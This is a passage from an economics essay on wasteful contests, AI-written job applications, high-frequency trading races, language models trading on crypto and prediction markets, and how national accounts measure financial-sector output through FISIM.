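Most of the evidence on AI in contests comes from hiring, probably because job platforms record every application and who got the work. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses records of about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on Freelancer.com from January 2021 to July 2024. The jobs had budgets of $30 to $250, and freelancers applied with a price and a short written proposal.

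Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and measured the time between an applicant's first click on the job and their application. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, freelancers who spent longer applying wrote better-fitting proposals and were more likely to finish the job successfully. Scoring one standard deviation higher on fit raised a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less.

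By 2024 the equivalent was about $15, and better proposals no longer predicted better work. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took less time scored higher. Average applications per job rose from 29 to 63, while employers filled slightly fewer of their jobs, so each application's chance of success fell to 45% of its earlier level.

The contest model predicts this increase in activity without any saving. The average time per application fell from 1.47 minutes to 1.08, but applications increased enough that applicants for a typical job together spent roughly 68 minutes, up from 43. These totals are rough because Galdin and Silbert could time only about 70% of applications and took the later average from 2024 alone. AI may not explain all of the increase. Freelancers who had never won a job on the site sent 21% of the later applications, up from 13%, and some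 may have joined for other reasons.

Employers could not keep up with the job applications they received. In the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin describes around 60 applications arriving within a few minutes. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers considered about 12 applications per job before ChatGPT and about 17 afterwards, but ignored a larger share of those they received.

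Galdin and Silbert isolated the effect on who gets hired by modeling the earlier market and simulating what would happen if proposals took no effort to write and therefore did not indicate ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5% because freelancers competed mainly on price. Freelancers' surplus fell by 4% and employers' surplus rose by less than 1%, so total surplus fell by 1%.

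The 1% fall in total surplus when proposals took no effort to write means that what employers learned from proposals was worth slightly more than the effort of writing them. It also means that most of the change was a transfer from able freelancers to less able ones, which the 1% figure alone does not show. The simulation does not measure the market after 2022, when some proposals still carried information and AI had also changed the work.

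*Labor market signals* (2026) reports a similar loss of information in cover letters. Language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but mainly in standardised passages. Recruiters gave those passages little weight, so applicants didn't get more interviews. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people. However, *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that giving applicants AI can either reduce or increase an evaluator's mistakes.

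Frankel and Kartik help explain when the information is worth its cost. In their basic model, the share of the reward that applicants use up in proving their ability is

β / (β + σ)

where β is the percentage by which the reward rises when an applicant seems 1% more able, and σ is the percentage by which the cost of a given signal falls when the applicant really is 1% more able. If both are 1, applicants use up half the reward. Making the test harder or easier for everyone in the same proportion changes nothing. But if AI helps weak applicants most, as it did with cover letters, σ falls. At a σ of 0.25 the share rises to 80%, provided that applicants can still prove anything at all.

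Employers may still gain from knowing which workers are able, because they can invest more in the right people. In a version where β and σ are both 2, signalling again uses up half the reward, so it is worthwhile only if that knowledge more than doubles the surplus that firms and workers can create. This is plausible for jobs where ability varies enormously, but much less plausible for routine jobs.

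### Grants, lawsuits and lobbying

Research grants are the same kind of contest. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health limited each lead researcher to six applications a year. It said that some researchers had submitted large numbers of applications, in one case more than 40 in a single round, and that AI tools may have written some of them. In the licence example, if submissions cost $1 and the official accepts only 900 from each of the ten agents, every agent has the same chance as before, but together they spend $9,000 instead of $90,000. With a limit, cheaper submissions do reduce total spending. The drawback is that a researcher with seven good ideas in a year can submit only six.

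Under the formula, two equal sides in a $100,000 lawsuit would spend $25,000 each. If AI made drafting ten times cheaper for both, they would still spend $25,000 each but file ten times as much, all of which the court would have to read. If only the richer side had the AI, it would nearly always win, however weak its case. Real lawsuits are less extreme because judges limit filings and the facts affect the outcome.

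Lobbying fits the formula badly. Interest groups often spend only a small fraction of what a political favour is worth to them, a puzzle that economists call the Tullock paradox. Voters may punish politicians who take large sums, and politicians who compete to grant favours may bid the price down. Cheap AI-written letters to legislators wouldn't remove either limit on spending, but they could still take up a lot of staff time.

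### Contests that produce something

Some contests exist to get people to make things, which is the strongest objection to treating all this spending as waste. Corchón separates contests that a government should stop, such as a fight over monopoly rights, from those it may want to subsidise, such as research competitions.

Suppose a company offers $100,000 for the best repair of a fault, and ten agents spend a total of $90,000 competing for it. If the winning repair is worth $400,000 to the company, total surplus rises by $310,000. Two agents would have spent only $50,000, so the other eight increase expected surplus only if they raise the expected value of the best repair by more than $40,000. They might do so if the agents try different approaches, but ten copies of the same model are likely to try similar ones and duplicate most of the work.

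Posner notes that the economist Arnold Plant criticised patents on similar grounds in 1934, arguing that the prospect of a monopoly draws more resources into invention than into work that earns only a competitive return. But research that wins no patent can still help other firms, unlike most losing bids for a licence.

AI may also change what contestants produce. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) models a contest in which people divide their effort between creative and mechanical work, and AI makes only the mechanical work more productive. Other things being equal, this gives them a reason to do less creative work. If judges reward polish, a competition for better repairs could produce ten well-presented versions of the same ordinary repair.

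## Do trading profits reflect a service to anyone else?

Agent C earned its $100 by learning good news moments before others did, in an example built so that the trade helped nobody. Real traders usually defend their profits by saying that those who search for news make prices more accurate, and that those who stand ready to buy and sell let other people trade when they want to. Both services do help others, but a trader can make money without providing either.

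### Early news about a harvest

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagined an economy whose only good is corn. Everyone has 100 bushels now and will have 200 next year if the harvest is good or 80 if it is bad. Everyone thinks a good harvest has a 60% chance. People can trade promises of next year's corn. A promise of one bushel if the harvest is good costs 0.3 bushels today. A promise of one bushel if it is bad costs more, 0.5 bushels, because corn would be scarcer then.

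Suppose one person secretly learns that the harvest will be good. They promise to hand over their 80 bushels if the harvest is bad, which they know won't happen, in exchange for 40 bushels today. They trade those 40 for promises of another 133 bushels if the harvest is good, so they end up with 333 instead of 200. The harvest is no bigger, so everyone else has 133 fewer bushels in total. If the whole community had heard the news at once, nobody could have made this trade, and everyone would still have had 200 bushels. So the community should pay nothing for the news, even though any one person would pay a lot to hear it first.

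Hirshleifer then let people plant. Each person can give up one bushel today to grow 2.5 more, but has to choose between a crop that yields only in a good year and one that yields only in a bad year. At the prices above, the bad-year crop is worth 1.25 bushels today and the good-year crop 0.75, so everyone plants for a bad year. The news is now useful, because if everyone hears that the harvest will be good, they all plant the good-year crop and have 202.5 bushels each instead of 200.

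But a person who learns the news secretly still plants the bad-year crop, because other people will pay 1.25 bushels for its promised yield. They end up with 337.5 bushels, while the economy grows no more corn than it would have without the news. Knowledge raises output here only when it reaches the people who decide what to plant, usually through prices. A trader who has already bought good-harvest promises has a reason to spread the news, because the price of those promises rises from 0.3 to 0.5 once everyone hears it.

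Suppose agent C likewise learns the good news a month early instead of moments early, and its buying pushes up the share price. A bank notices the higher price and lends the company money to expand a month sooner, which creates $60 of surplus. C still earns $100, but total surplus now rises by $50 instead of falling by $10.

Hirshleifer distinguished foreknowledge of things that time will reveal anyway, such as the weather, from discovery of things that stay hidden until someone finds them. A trader who works out that a company has faked its accounts has discovered something, since the fraud might otherwise continue for years, while one who reads an earnings report a millisecond early has only foreknowledge.

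Speculation might even pay for inventions. Eli Whitney spent years defending the patent on his cotton gin, mostly without success, but he could also have bought land suitable for cotton, since he was the first to know it was about to become more valuable. Hirshleifer pointed out, however, that the size of such price changes isn't necessarily related to the value of the invention, so speculative profits could pay an inventor far too much or far too little.

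### What traders can offer in return

In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained why prices can't contain much information unless people can profit from gathering it and trading on it. Suppose that studying a company properly costs $1,000. If the share price already reflected everything the study would reveal, nobody who paid the $1,000 could earn it back. People would stop doing the research, and the price would stop reflecting it. Prices therefore have to be wrong often enough for the people who correct them to cover their costs. On this account, people who lose money to informed traders are paying for research whose findings everyone else gets for free through the price.

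Share prices also matter to people who never trade. A company whose shares rise can raise money more cheaply, and its managers may learn from the price what investors think of a plan. If investors expect a new product to fail, a falling share price might persuade the managers to drop it before spending much on it.

But an informed trader's profit depends on how wrong the price is and how many people will trade at it, not on how much anyone's decisions improve. Grossman and Stiglitz explain why some trading profit is necessary, but their argument leaves open whether a particular trader earned too much.

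Market makers provide the other service. They quote a price at which they will buy and a slightly higher one at which they will sell, so that someone who needs cash today doesn't have to wait for a buyer. Part of the gap between the two prices, called the spread, pays for this convenience, and the rest covers losses to people who know more than the market maker. Suppose one order in ten comes from a trader who knows that the share price is about to move by 10 cents. If the market maker charges everyone 1 cent, it loses 9 cents on that order and earns a total of 9 cents on the other nine, so it breaks even and the informed trader's profit comes from its ordinary customers.

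A spread is a fair price for the service only if market makers compete, and trading algorithms can learn not to.

### Have prices become more accurate?

If informed traders earn their profits by making prices more accurate, the improvement should be measurable. Bai, Philippon and Savov (2016), in *Have financial markets become more informative?*, tested how well share prices predicted companies' future profits. For each year from 1960, they compared companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, controlling for current earnings and industry. By 2010, their measure of price informativeness had risen by 60% for earnings three years ahead and by 80% for earnings five years ahead. It had risen only modestly for the following year's earnings, which are easier to predict from current ones.

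The evidence for this result is mixed. In the first version of the paper, Bai, Philippon and Savov (2013) used both stock and bond prices and found that they had not become more informative since 1960. In the later version, prices outside the S&P 500 seem to have become less informative, which the three economists attribute to a changing mix of companies. Farboodi and colleagues (2020) found that the improvement was concentrated in large, growing companies, while the prices of small ones had become no more informative, or less so.

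Dessaint, Frésard and Foucault (2020) raised a different problem. New kinds of data, such as social media posts, help analysts forecast near-term earnings but can make their long-term forecasts worse by drawing attention away from the distant future. socialscience.international's *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Financial Markets More Informative?* discusses both challenges and notes that long-term information matters more for deciding where to invest.

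A price can also predict profits without telling managers anything new. If a company announces a successful drug trial and its shares rise, the price now predicts higher profits, but the managers already knew about the trial. Bai and colleagues therefore looked at companies' investment, and found that share prices had become better predictors of research spending, though not of spending on buildings and equipment. Companies' investment had also become a better predictor of their later earnings. Prices had improved most for growing companies, where outsiders are most likely to know something that managers don't. This is reasonable but indirect evidence that traders produced new information.

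It also cost money. Bai and colleagues cite figures showing that US spending on working out what securities are worth rose from 0.3% to 1% of GDP after 1980. More accurate prices may have been worth the extra spending, but nobody has shown that they were.

### Races that last millionths of a second

Some of this spending buys only speed. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York, both of which track the S&P 500. Their prices move almost perfectly together over a minute but not over a millisecond, according to a Richmond Fed summary of the study. When the futures price rises, a fast trader can sell the contract and buy the fund before the fund's price catches up.

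In 2005 such an opportunity typically lasted 97 milliseconds. By 2011 it lasted 7, because firms had bought faster equipment. The faster connections only raised the speed a firm needed to win. The profit from each opportunity stayed the same, just as cheaper submissions in the licence contest didn't reduce what rivals spent.

The losers in these races are usually market makers. Suppose ten equally fast firms see the futures price rise, and one of them has a standing offer in New York to sell the fund at the old price. It sends a message to cancel the offer, and the other nine send messages to accept it. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the firm with the offer has only a one-in-ten chance of cancelling it first. All ten firms acted on the same public fact, so the winner adds no information that the New York price wasn't already about to reflect. Market makers expect these losses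 and widen their spreads to cover them, so ordinary investors end up paying.

Such races are hard to measure with ordinary exchange records, which list trades and standing offers but not the firms that arrived too late. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used the messages that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. It found about one race per minute in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they made up about 20% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of both the wins and the losses.

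The average race was worth only about half a tick, where a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races cost investors about 0.5 basis points of the value they trade, or $5 on a $100,000 trade. They calculated that ending the races would make trading 17% cheaper, and that the prizes total around $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

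Part of the $5 billion moves from investors to fast firms, so not all of it is waste. Society loses whatever those firms spend on cables, radio towers and engineers to compete for the money, and the benefit of any trades that investors give up because of wider spreads. The firms also do useful work, often as market makers, and trading became much cheaper as computers replaced human dealers. The 17% is an estimate of how much cheaper it could still become.

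### Auctions instead of races

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short time, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. A firm that is one millionth of a second faster than its rivals would benefit only if news arrived in the last millionth of a second before an auction, which would happen one time in 100,000. The rest of the time, the market maker could cancel its old offer before the auction. If it failed to, the several firms wanting to buy would have to bid against each other until the price reached its new level.

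Waiting a tenth of a second for an auction hardly matters to an ordinary investor, but it could be a problem for a market maker. A market maker that has just sold shares usually wants to buy something similar at once to limit its risk. With auctions it would have to wait for the next one, perhaps on another exchange with a different timetable. An exchange that switched to auctions by itself might also lose traders to exchanges that didn't. Taiwan's stock exchange, which had matched orders in batches every few seconds, moved to continuous trading in 2020.

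Exchanges may not want to end the races. According to a16z crypto's summary of a talk by Budish, modern stock exchanges make their money from selling data and speed rather than trading fees, which affects how willing they are to change their design. Auctions also wouldn't affect contests over information that is minutes or days ahead of the market, where the advantage comes from better analysis rather than faster cables.

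### Expertise as an arms race

Better analysis can be wasteful too. *Financial Expertise as an Arms Race* (Glode, Green and Lowery, 2012) models firms that trade securities with each other and can pay to get better at valuing them. Expertise protects a firm in bargaining because trading partners are less likely to make a poor offer to a firm that will recognise it.

Suppose two firms often trade with each other, and each deal creates $100 of value because one firm wants to get rid of a risk that the other can easily bear. If neither has experts, they get $50 each. If one firm spends $15 per deal on experts, it gets $70 of the $100 and keeps $55 after paying them. The other firm is left with $30. If it also spends $15 per deal on experts, the firms split the $100 equally again and it keeps $35. Both firms therefore hire experts, and each earns $35 per deal instead of $50.

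The $30 that the two firms spend on each deal produces nothing. Glode, Green and Lowery found that expertise can do more damage when markets become volatile. Each firm then worries that the other wants to sell because it knows something bad, so some good deals fall through. If half of them do, each firm's average income in the example drops from $35 to $10.

AI could make this sort of expertise much cheaper. If its cost fell from $15 to $1, each firm would keep $49 in calm markets, unless both bought more of it in response. But cheap expertise wouldn't make the firms less suspicious of each other in a crisis, and could make them more suspicious.

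The model leaves out the good that analysts do when they stop a bank from lending to a hopeless project. The economist Pablo Kurlat has estimated how the social value of such expertise compares with its private value in one bond market.

### Language models as traders

Since 2025 several groups have given language models money to trade with. In the first season of Alpha Arena, the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency for just over two weeks. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the contest as a test of whether a model could trade systematically with very little guidance. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek's model with $10,489. The other four lost between 42% and 59% of their money, so the combined total fell from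 $60,000 to about $42,300.

The models traded futures contracts, in which one side gains what the other loses, apart from fees. Qwen's $2,231 therefore came from whoever took the other side of its bets. Qwen provided a service if those traders owned cryptocurrency and wanted protection against a fall in its price, but not if they were just betting the other way. The final balances don't show why those traders made their bets. Qwen's profit may also reflect luck, since one or two of six models could easily finish ahead by chance after two weeks in a volatile market.

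Profits from shares are harder to trace. *When Agents Trade* (2025) describes a live contest that year in which InvestorAgent, a system running on GPT-4.1, gained 40.83% on Tesla shares, and takes this as evidence that agents can trade profitably. But Tesla's shares would almost certainly have risen without InvestorAgent, and somebody else would have owned the ones it bought. The gain mostly moved from one owner to another, unless the seller particularly wanted to sell at that moment or the purchase brought new information into the share price.

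It also isn't clear that such gains reflect skill. InvestorAgent made 3.79% on another company's shares with GPT-4.1 but lost 6.89% on the same shares with Claude Sonnet 4. In *StockBench* (2025), most agents failed to beat a simple baseline strategy. In the 50-day live trials of *LiveTradeBench* (2025), models that did well in one market didn't necessarily do well in another.

Hong (2026) reports in *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* that Scalable Capital now lets people trade through AI assistants, and that Claude beat human traders 76% of the time in one test. Not everyone can achieve such a record, because beating other traders requires them to do worse. An assistant might still create value by keeping its user from trading too often or taking foolish risks.

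The longest of these contests with real money took place on prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on the exchange Kalshi for 57 days. All six lost money, from 16% for Zhipu's GLM-4.7 to 30.8% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, for a combined loss of about $14,400. Models that did more research didn't do better.

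Other traders and the exchange received that $14,400. The models got liquidity in return for some of it, because their orders traded immediately at whatever price was available. Zhang and colleagues note that the spread on such markets is often 2 to 5 cents, so a model that buys at 50 cents and can sell only at 48 has lost 4% of its money. The rest of the loss came from being wrong. Traders who make mistakes also help make prices accurate, because informed traders recover the cost of their research by trading against them. These models traded too little to affect prices much in either direction.

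Short contests can be very misleading about skill. An early version of xAI's Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% after less than four weeks and finished down 20%. The same six models also traded on Polymarket, another prediction market, for the last four weeks and lost only about 1% on average, though one never made a trade. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) cites the Kalshi losses as a reason to let a language model make the forecasts while fixed rules outside its control set the size of each bet. The six models date from around the end of 2025, and newer ones may well make profits, which would come from the same kind of people who took the $14,400.

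### Who pays the winners on Polymarket

Automated traders already make a lot of money on prediction markets. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) examined 588 million trades on Polymarket, worth $67 billion. Among users who made money, the top 1% took 76.5% of the profits. A Washington Post analysis based on this research, described in FlowingData's *More people losing money in prediction markets* (2026), found that many of the big winners appeared to be professionals who placed thousands or even millions of automated bets. The data don't separate language-model agents from ordinary trading programs.

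Polymarket's users trade with one another, so the winners' money comes from other users. According to Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows*, bookmakers often limit or ban people who keep winning, but Polymarket doesn't. This makes it attractive to professionals.

The losers did receive liquidity. Akey and colleagues found that successful traders mostly posted offers and waited, while unsuccessful ones accepted existing offers. But the price of that liquidity explains little of what they lost. Zang, Andrade and Nakajima (2026), in *Who Aggregates Information?*, examined about 24 hours of bets on whether the price of Bitcoin would rise or fall over the next five minutes. Market makers gained $45,300 and retail traders lost $66,700. The market makers made their money by ending up with the underpriced side of the bet. More than 91% of the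 regular market makers' profit came from holding bets until they paid out, and the rest came from buying and selling before then.

Whether trading gave anyone useful information depends on the question traders were betting on. The Jerusalem Post reports on a study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, which found that about 3% of traders account for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer. As a result, prices can be very accurate. For example, City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* reports that the markets were right about company earnings 78% of the time one day before the announcement, compared with 62% for analysts.

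Even so, the company announces its earnings the next day, and few people can make a better decision by knowing them a day early. A good forecast of an epidemic or a change in the law could be valuable for months. The five-minute Bitcoin bets are at the other extreme, since everyone learns the answer before they could act on a forecast.

People may still pay a great deal to settle such questions. Hirshleifer gave the example of a horse race that costs $100 to run, when knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. An owner who is sure of winning $90 in bets wouldn't pay for the race alone, but several owners who are each sure of their own horse will share the cost. Spectators may enjoy the race, and gamblers on Polymarket may enjoy their bets, a benefit that the gamblers' account balances don't include.

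Any benefit to others is harder to find when traders interfere with the result of a bet. If a bet depends on an asset's price at a set moment, someone who holds the bet can trade the asset just beforehand to push the price in their favour. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that retail traders lost $7.6 million in rounds that others manipulated in this way. They lost an average of $4,715 per manipulated round, compared with $221 in a normal one, and nearly all of the extra money went to the manipulators. The manipulators' trades also moved the asset's price for reasons unrelated to its value, so anyone else who relied on that price was worse informed.

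## How has the output of finance been measured, and what went wrong?

Statisticians who calculate GDP have to decide how much of what banks, brokers and fund managers earn is payment for a service. They can see the income but often can't see what customers got for it, and someone looking at an AI agent's bank balance has a similar problem. Statisticians usually infer the value of the service from the income, and the 2008 financial crisis showed how badly this can go wrong.

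An industry's value added is the value of what it sells minus its intermediate consumption, the goods and services it buys from other firms and uses up. GDP is the sum of value added across the economy. *The Contribution of the Financial Sector* (Haldane, Brennan and Madouros, 2010) uses a used-car dealer as an easy case. The dealer's value added is what it earns from selling cars minus what it pays for them. If the dealer's income rises, statisticians can count the cars to see whether it sold more or just charged more.

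Much of what a bank does has no price and no obvious unit. It may let people store money and pay bills for free, and earn income by lending out their deposits at a higher rate. It is unclear whether two £50 loans to the same customer are more output than one £100 loan. Burgess (2011), in *Measuring financial sector output and its contribution to UK GDP*, repeats a similar puzzle about shares: selling ten in one block seems to take no more work than selling one, unless the seller has to find several buyers. In 2006, fees and commissions made up only about 30% of UK banks' gross output, and another 40% was the estimated value of services they didn't charge for directly.

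### How interest margins became output

Suppose a bank has $900 of deposits and $100 of its shareholders' money, and lends out all $1,000. It pays depositors 2% and charges borrowers 7%. It also collects $8 in fees and spends $13 on rent, software and other purchases.

Early national accountants regarded interest as a transfer of income from borrower to lender, not as payment for anything produced. On that view, only the bank's fees count as output, so its value added is −$5, although its customers plainly get something from it. Statisticians avoided this result by estimating a service charge from the gap between the interest banks received and the interest they paid. But the 1968 edition of the System of National Accounts, the United Nations manual that most countries follow, treated the whole charge as a purchase by an imaginary industry that produced nothing. That industry's negative value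 added cancelled the banks' service charge, so the charge added nothing to GDP.

The 1993 edition introduced the term "financial intermediation services indirectly measured", or FISIM, and recommended dividing these services among the banks' actual customers. With this change, services to households and foreigners add to GDP. Services to other firms count as intermediate consumption, so they raise the banks' value added and lower that of the firms using them.

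The formula is

FISIM = loans × (lending rate − reference rate) + deposits × (reference rate − deposit rate)

The reference rate is supposed to be the pure cost of borrowing money, with no service included. For most loans and deposits, UK statisticians used Bank Rate, the interest rate that the Bank of England sets. If the reference rate is 4%, the bank in the example provides $30 of services to borrowers and $18 to depositors, a total of $48. Adding its fees and subtracting its purchases gives a value added of $43. (The bank's interest income exceeds its interest payments by $52. The formula treats the other $4 as an ordinary 4% return on the shareholders' $100.)

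This is reasonable if customers accept a worse rate in exchange for something they want. Burgess imagines a customer with £500 in a high street bank that pays 3% when the reference rate is 5%, which makes the bank's service worth £10 a year. An internet bank would pay 4.5%, which makes its service worth £2.50. Burgess treats the £7.50 difference as the value the customer places on being able to walk into a branch.

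But the customer may never have heard of the internet account, or may dread the paperwork of moving. Haldane and colleagues cite a 2008 study by the UK's Office of Fair Trading, which found that fewer than 6% of personal current accounts moved between banks in a year. Low switching doesn't prove customers get a bad deal. But if half of the £7.50 comes from inertia, that half is a transfer to the bank, and the formula still counts it as a service.

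### A record quarter during a banking collapse

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Over the next three months, the shares of the major global banks lost about half their value, or roughly $640 billion. Haldane and colleagues point out that in the same quarter, the value added of UK finance grew at its fastest pace on record, before adjusting for inflation, and reached 9% of the economy. The sector's operating surplus (roughly its profit) rose by £5 billion to £20 billion, also the largest quarterly increase on record.

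FISIM explains part of this. When banks expect more borrowers to default, they raise their lending rates to cover the losses. Suppose the bank in the example expects its yearly loan losses to rise from $5 to $25 and raises its lending rate from 7% to 9%.

| | Calm year | Nervous year |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate on loans | 7% | 9% |
| FISIM on loans | $30 | $50 |
| FISIM on deposits | $18 | $18 |
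| Total FISIM | $48 | $68 |
| Expected losses on loans | $5 | $25 |
| FISIM minus expected losses | $43 | $43 |

The borrowers get the same loans as before and the bank expects to be no better off, but the bank's measured services grow by 42%. Statisticians don't subtract losses from defaults, because national accounts treat a default as a loss of wealth, not a cost of production.

Trading has a similar problem. Burgess explains that when a bank sells foreign currency for more than the mid-market price, the margin counts as output, but gains or losses on the bank's holdings do not. The market maker that charged 1 cent on each of ten orders, just enough to cover its loss to an informed trader, would still add 10 cents to measured output. Wider spreads in a crisis can therefore also raise measured output.

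Wider margins don't affect real (inflation-adjusted) growth, because UK statisticians hold the margins on loans and deposits at their base-year level. In Burgess's figures, real financial output still rose by 5% in 2008, while GDP fell by 0.1%. Real FISIM follows the stock of loans and deposits, adjusted for general inflation, and that stock can grow without the bank doing more work. The number of mortgages UK lenders approved was fairly stable between 2002 and 2007, but the inflation-adjusted stock of mortgage debt rose by almost 60%. When house prices rise faster than other prices, a bank that lends more against the same house appears to have provided more service.

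Burgess accepts that larger loans may need more careful checking. But the crisis showed that some banks had been checking borrowers less well, and no one could have seen this at the time from the banks' margins or the size of their loan books.

Bank profits misled investors as well. UK banks earned about 7% a year on their shareholders' money until around 1970, and later earned more than 20%. Haldane and colleagues found that nearly all of the increase since 2000 came from banks borrowing more. A bank that earns 1% on $1,000 of assets makes a 10% return for shareholders if they put in $100, and a 25% return if they put in $40. In the second case, a 4% fall in the value of the assets wipes the shareholders out.

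Other firms earned steady premiums by insuring against disasters that seemed unlikely. The capital markets business of the insurer AIG reported a total of $2.3 billion in operating income from 2003 to 2006, which in 2006 still looked like the reward for a valuable service. It lost around $40 billion in 2008 alone.

### Taking out the pay for risk

Basu, Inklaar and Wang (2008), in *The Value of Risk*, argue that a bank's output is the service of investigating borrowers before lending and monitoring them afterwards. They exclude bearing risk, because a household that buys a company's bond takes on the same kind of risk and nobody counts that as output. The value of the bank's service is the difference between the interest rate on the loan and the return on an equally risky bond.

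If bonds as risky as the example bank's loans return 5.5% in the calm year and 7.5% in the nervous one, the bank's services to borrowers are worth $15 in both years, instead of $30 and $50.

This method also removes an inconsistency in the usual one. If a manufacturer replaces its bonds with a bank loan at the same interest rate, the usual method counts part of the interest as a purchase of bank services, so the manufacturer's measured value added falls even though its factory makes the same goods.

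Basu and colleagues applied the method to US commercial banks from 1997 to 2007. They compared mortgages with mortgage-backed securities, consumer loans with securities backed by car loans and credit card debt, and business loans with commercial paper, which is short-term company debt. They found that official figures overstated the output inferred from interest margins by 45% on average, total bank output by 21% and GDP by 0.3%. For the last quarter of 2007, the correction cut the estimated value of services to borrowers from $205 billion to $88.2 billion. Measured GDP fell by less than half as much, because many borrowers were businesses, and lowering the estimate of the bank services they used raised their own measured value added.

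The three economists also checked whether the corrected figures were more plausible than the official ones. In the official figures, profits and other returns to capital made up 59% of banks' value added, a higher share than in oil refining. The correction reduced this to 42%, the same as for private industry as a whole. The official figures also implied that banks earned 17.8% a year on their buildings and equipment, compared with 9.3% across the private sector. The correction removed that gap too. This is good evidence for the correction, though banks could also earn unusually high returns because they face little competition.

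The size of the correction is uncertain. The securities were probably safer than the loans, which would make the correction too small. But Basu and colleagues assumed that all the extra interest on the riskier business loans was compensation for risk. Such loans probably also need more checking, and if some of the interest paid for that, the correction would be too large.

A later study by Colangelo and Inklaar put the correction for the euro area at up to 40% of FISIM. Burgess calculated that the same percentage cut would lower finance's weight in UK GDP from 7.7% to 6.1%. In an article for VoxEU, Haldane and Madouros (2011) applied cuts of 25% to 40% to the entire UK financial sector, reducing it from about 10% of GDP to between 6% and 7.5%. Burgess's smaller adjustment seems better, because the study removed pay for risk from interest margins, and much of finance's income comes from fees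 and insurance instead.

Haldane and Madouros also pointed out that banks didn't bear all the risk they were paid for, since governments rescued the largest ones. If depositors in the example accept 1% interest instead of 2% because they expect a rescue, FISIM, and so the bank's measured output, rises by $9, even though taxpayers carry the risk. They put this hidden subsidy at hundreds of billions of dollars a year for the 25 or so largest global banks between 2007 and 2010. Before the crisis, the largest banks together made about $170 billion a year in profit.

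These errors have only a small effect on GDP as a whole. Burgess estimates that overstated financial output added no more than 0.1 percentage points to annual UK growth in the decade before the crisis. Official figures may also have missed some genuine growth, since statisticians didn't survey hedge funds. The errors matter much more for judging finance, because they make the industry look more productive than it is and its business customers less productive than they are.

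Comparing loans with equally risky bonds works only if someone has judged the risk correctly. In an example from Haldane and colleagues, a bank lends £100 at 7%. It believes the borrower is fairly safe, and the market charges such borrowers 6%, so the bank appears to have produced £1 of service. If the borrower is risky enough that the market would charge 7%, the bank has produced nothing, because its only service was to assess the borrower's risk, and it got that wrong. Before the crisis, investors across whole markets misjudged risk in this way for years, and a statistician relying on market prices would have made the same mistake.

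The official rules have changed less than the critics wanted. The 2025 System of National Accounts gives FISIM a clearer name, "implicit financial services on loans and deposits", but statisticians following it still infer the value of the service from the interest margin.

### Did finance grow by serving or by extracting?

Financial services grew from 4.9% of US GDP in 1980 to 8.3% in 2006 (Malkiel, 2013, *Asset Management Fees and the Growth of Finance*). Economists disagree about whether customers got more service for the money.

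One way is to compare finance's income with a separate measure of what it does. Philippon (2011), in *Has the U.S. Finance Industry Become Less Efficient?*, did this for 140 years of US history. He estimated the quantity of loans, shares, deposits and other assets that the industry created and looked after, then divided the industry's income by that quantity to get a cost per dollar of assets. In this early draft, he concluded that the cost was higher than a century before, and suggested that growth in trading of doubtful social value had cancelled out the savings from computers.

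The version that Philippon published in 2015 was more cautious. It found that the cost had stayed at around 1.5% to 2% a year for 130 years, and that most changes in finance's share of GDP came from changes in the quantity of assets:

finance's share of GDP = cost per dollar of assets × assets as a multiple of GDP

If finance costs 2% of the assets it looks after, it takes 4% of GDP when those assets are worth twice GDP and 8% when they are worth four times GDP. On this evidence, finance grew mainly because it had more assets to look after. Strangely, the percentage cost didn't fall, even though computers have made it much cheaper to keep records and process trades.

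Philippon's measure is better than FISIM because it doesn't infer the quantity of service from the income. But it counts assets in dollars, and many financial firms charge a percentage of assets. If a fund manager charges 1% a year and share prices double, the manager's income and the assets both double. The cost per dollar stays the same, so the manager appears to have done twice as much work. Some assets also take more work per dollar than others. A loan to a young company, for example, takes more investigation than one to a large, established firm. Philippon tried to adjust for such differences and found them important.

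The economists Robin Greenwood and David Scharfstein (2013) found that most of finance's growth since 1980 came from managing investments and lending to households. Household debt rose from 48% of GDP in 1980 to 99% in 2007, mostly through mortgages. Investment fees grew about as fast as the assets under management, which grew largely because share prices rose. Greenwood and Scharfstein thought professional management had helped many people own a wide range of shares and had probably made it cheaper for companies to raise money. They also thought its persistently high price could attract more people to the industry than society needs.

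According to Tan's (2013) *Asset Management Fees and the Growth of Finance (Digest Summary)*, Malkiel found that actively managed funds neither consistently beat index funds nor made markets more efficient. Tan describes the extra fees active funds charge as deadweight losses, though the fee itself is a transfer from investor to manager.

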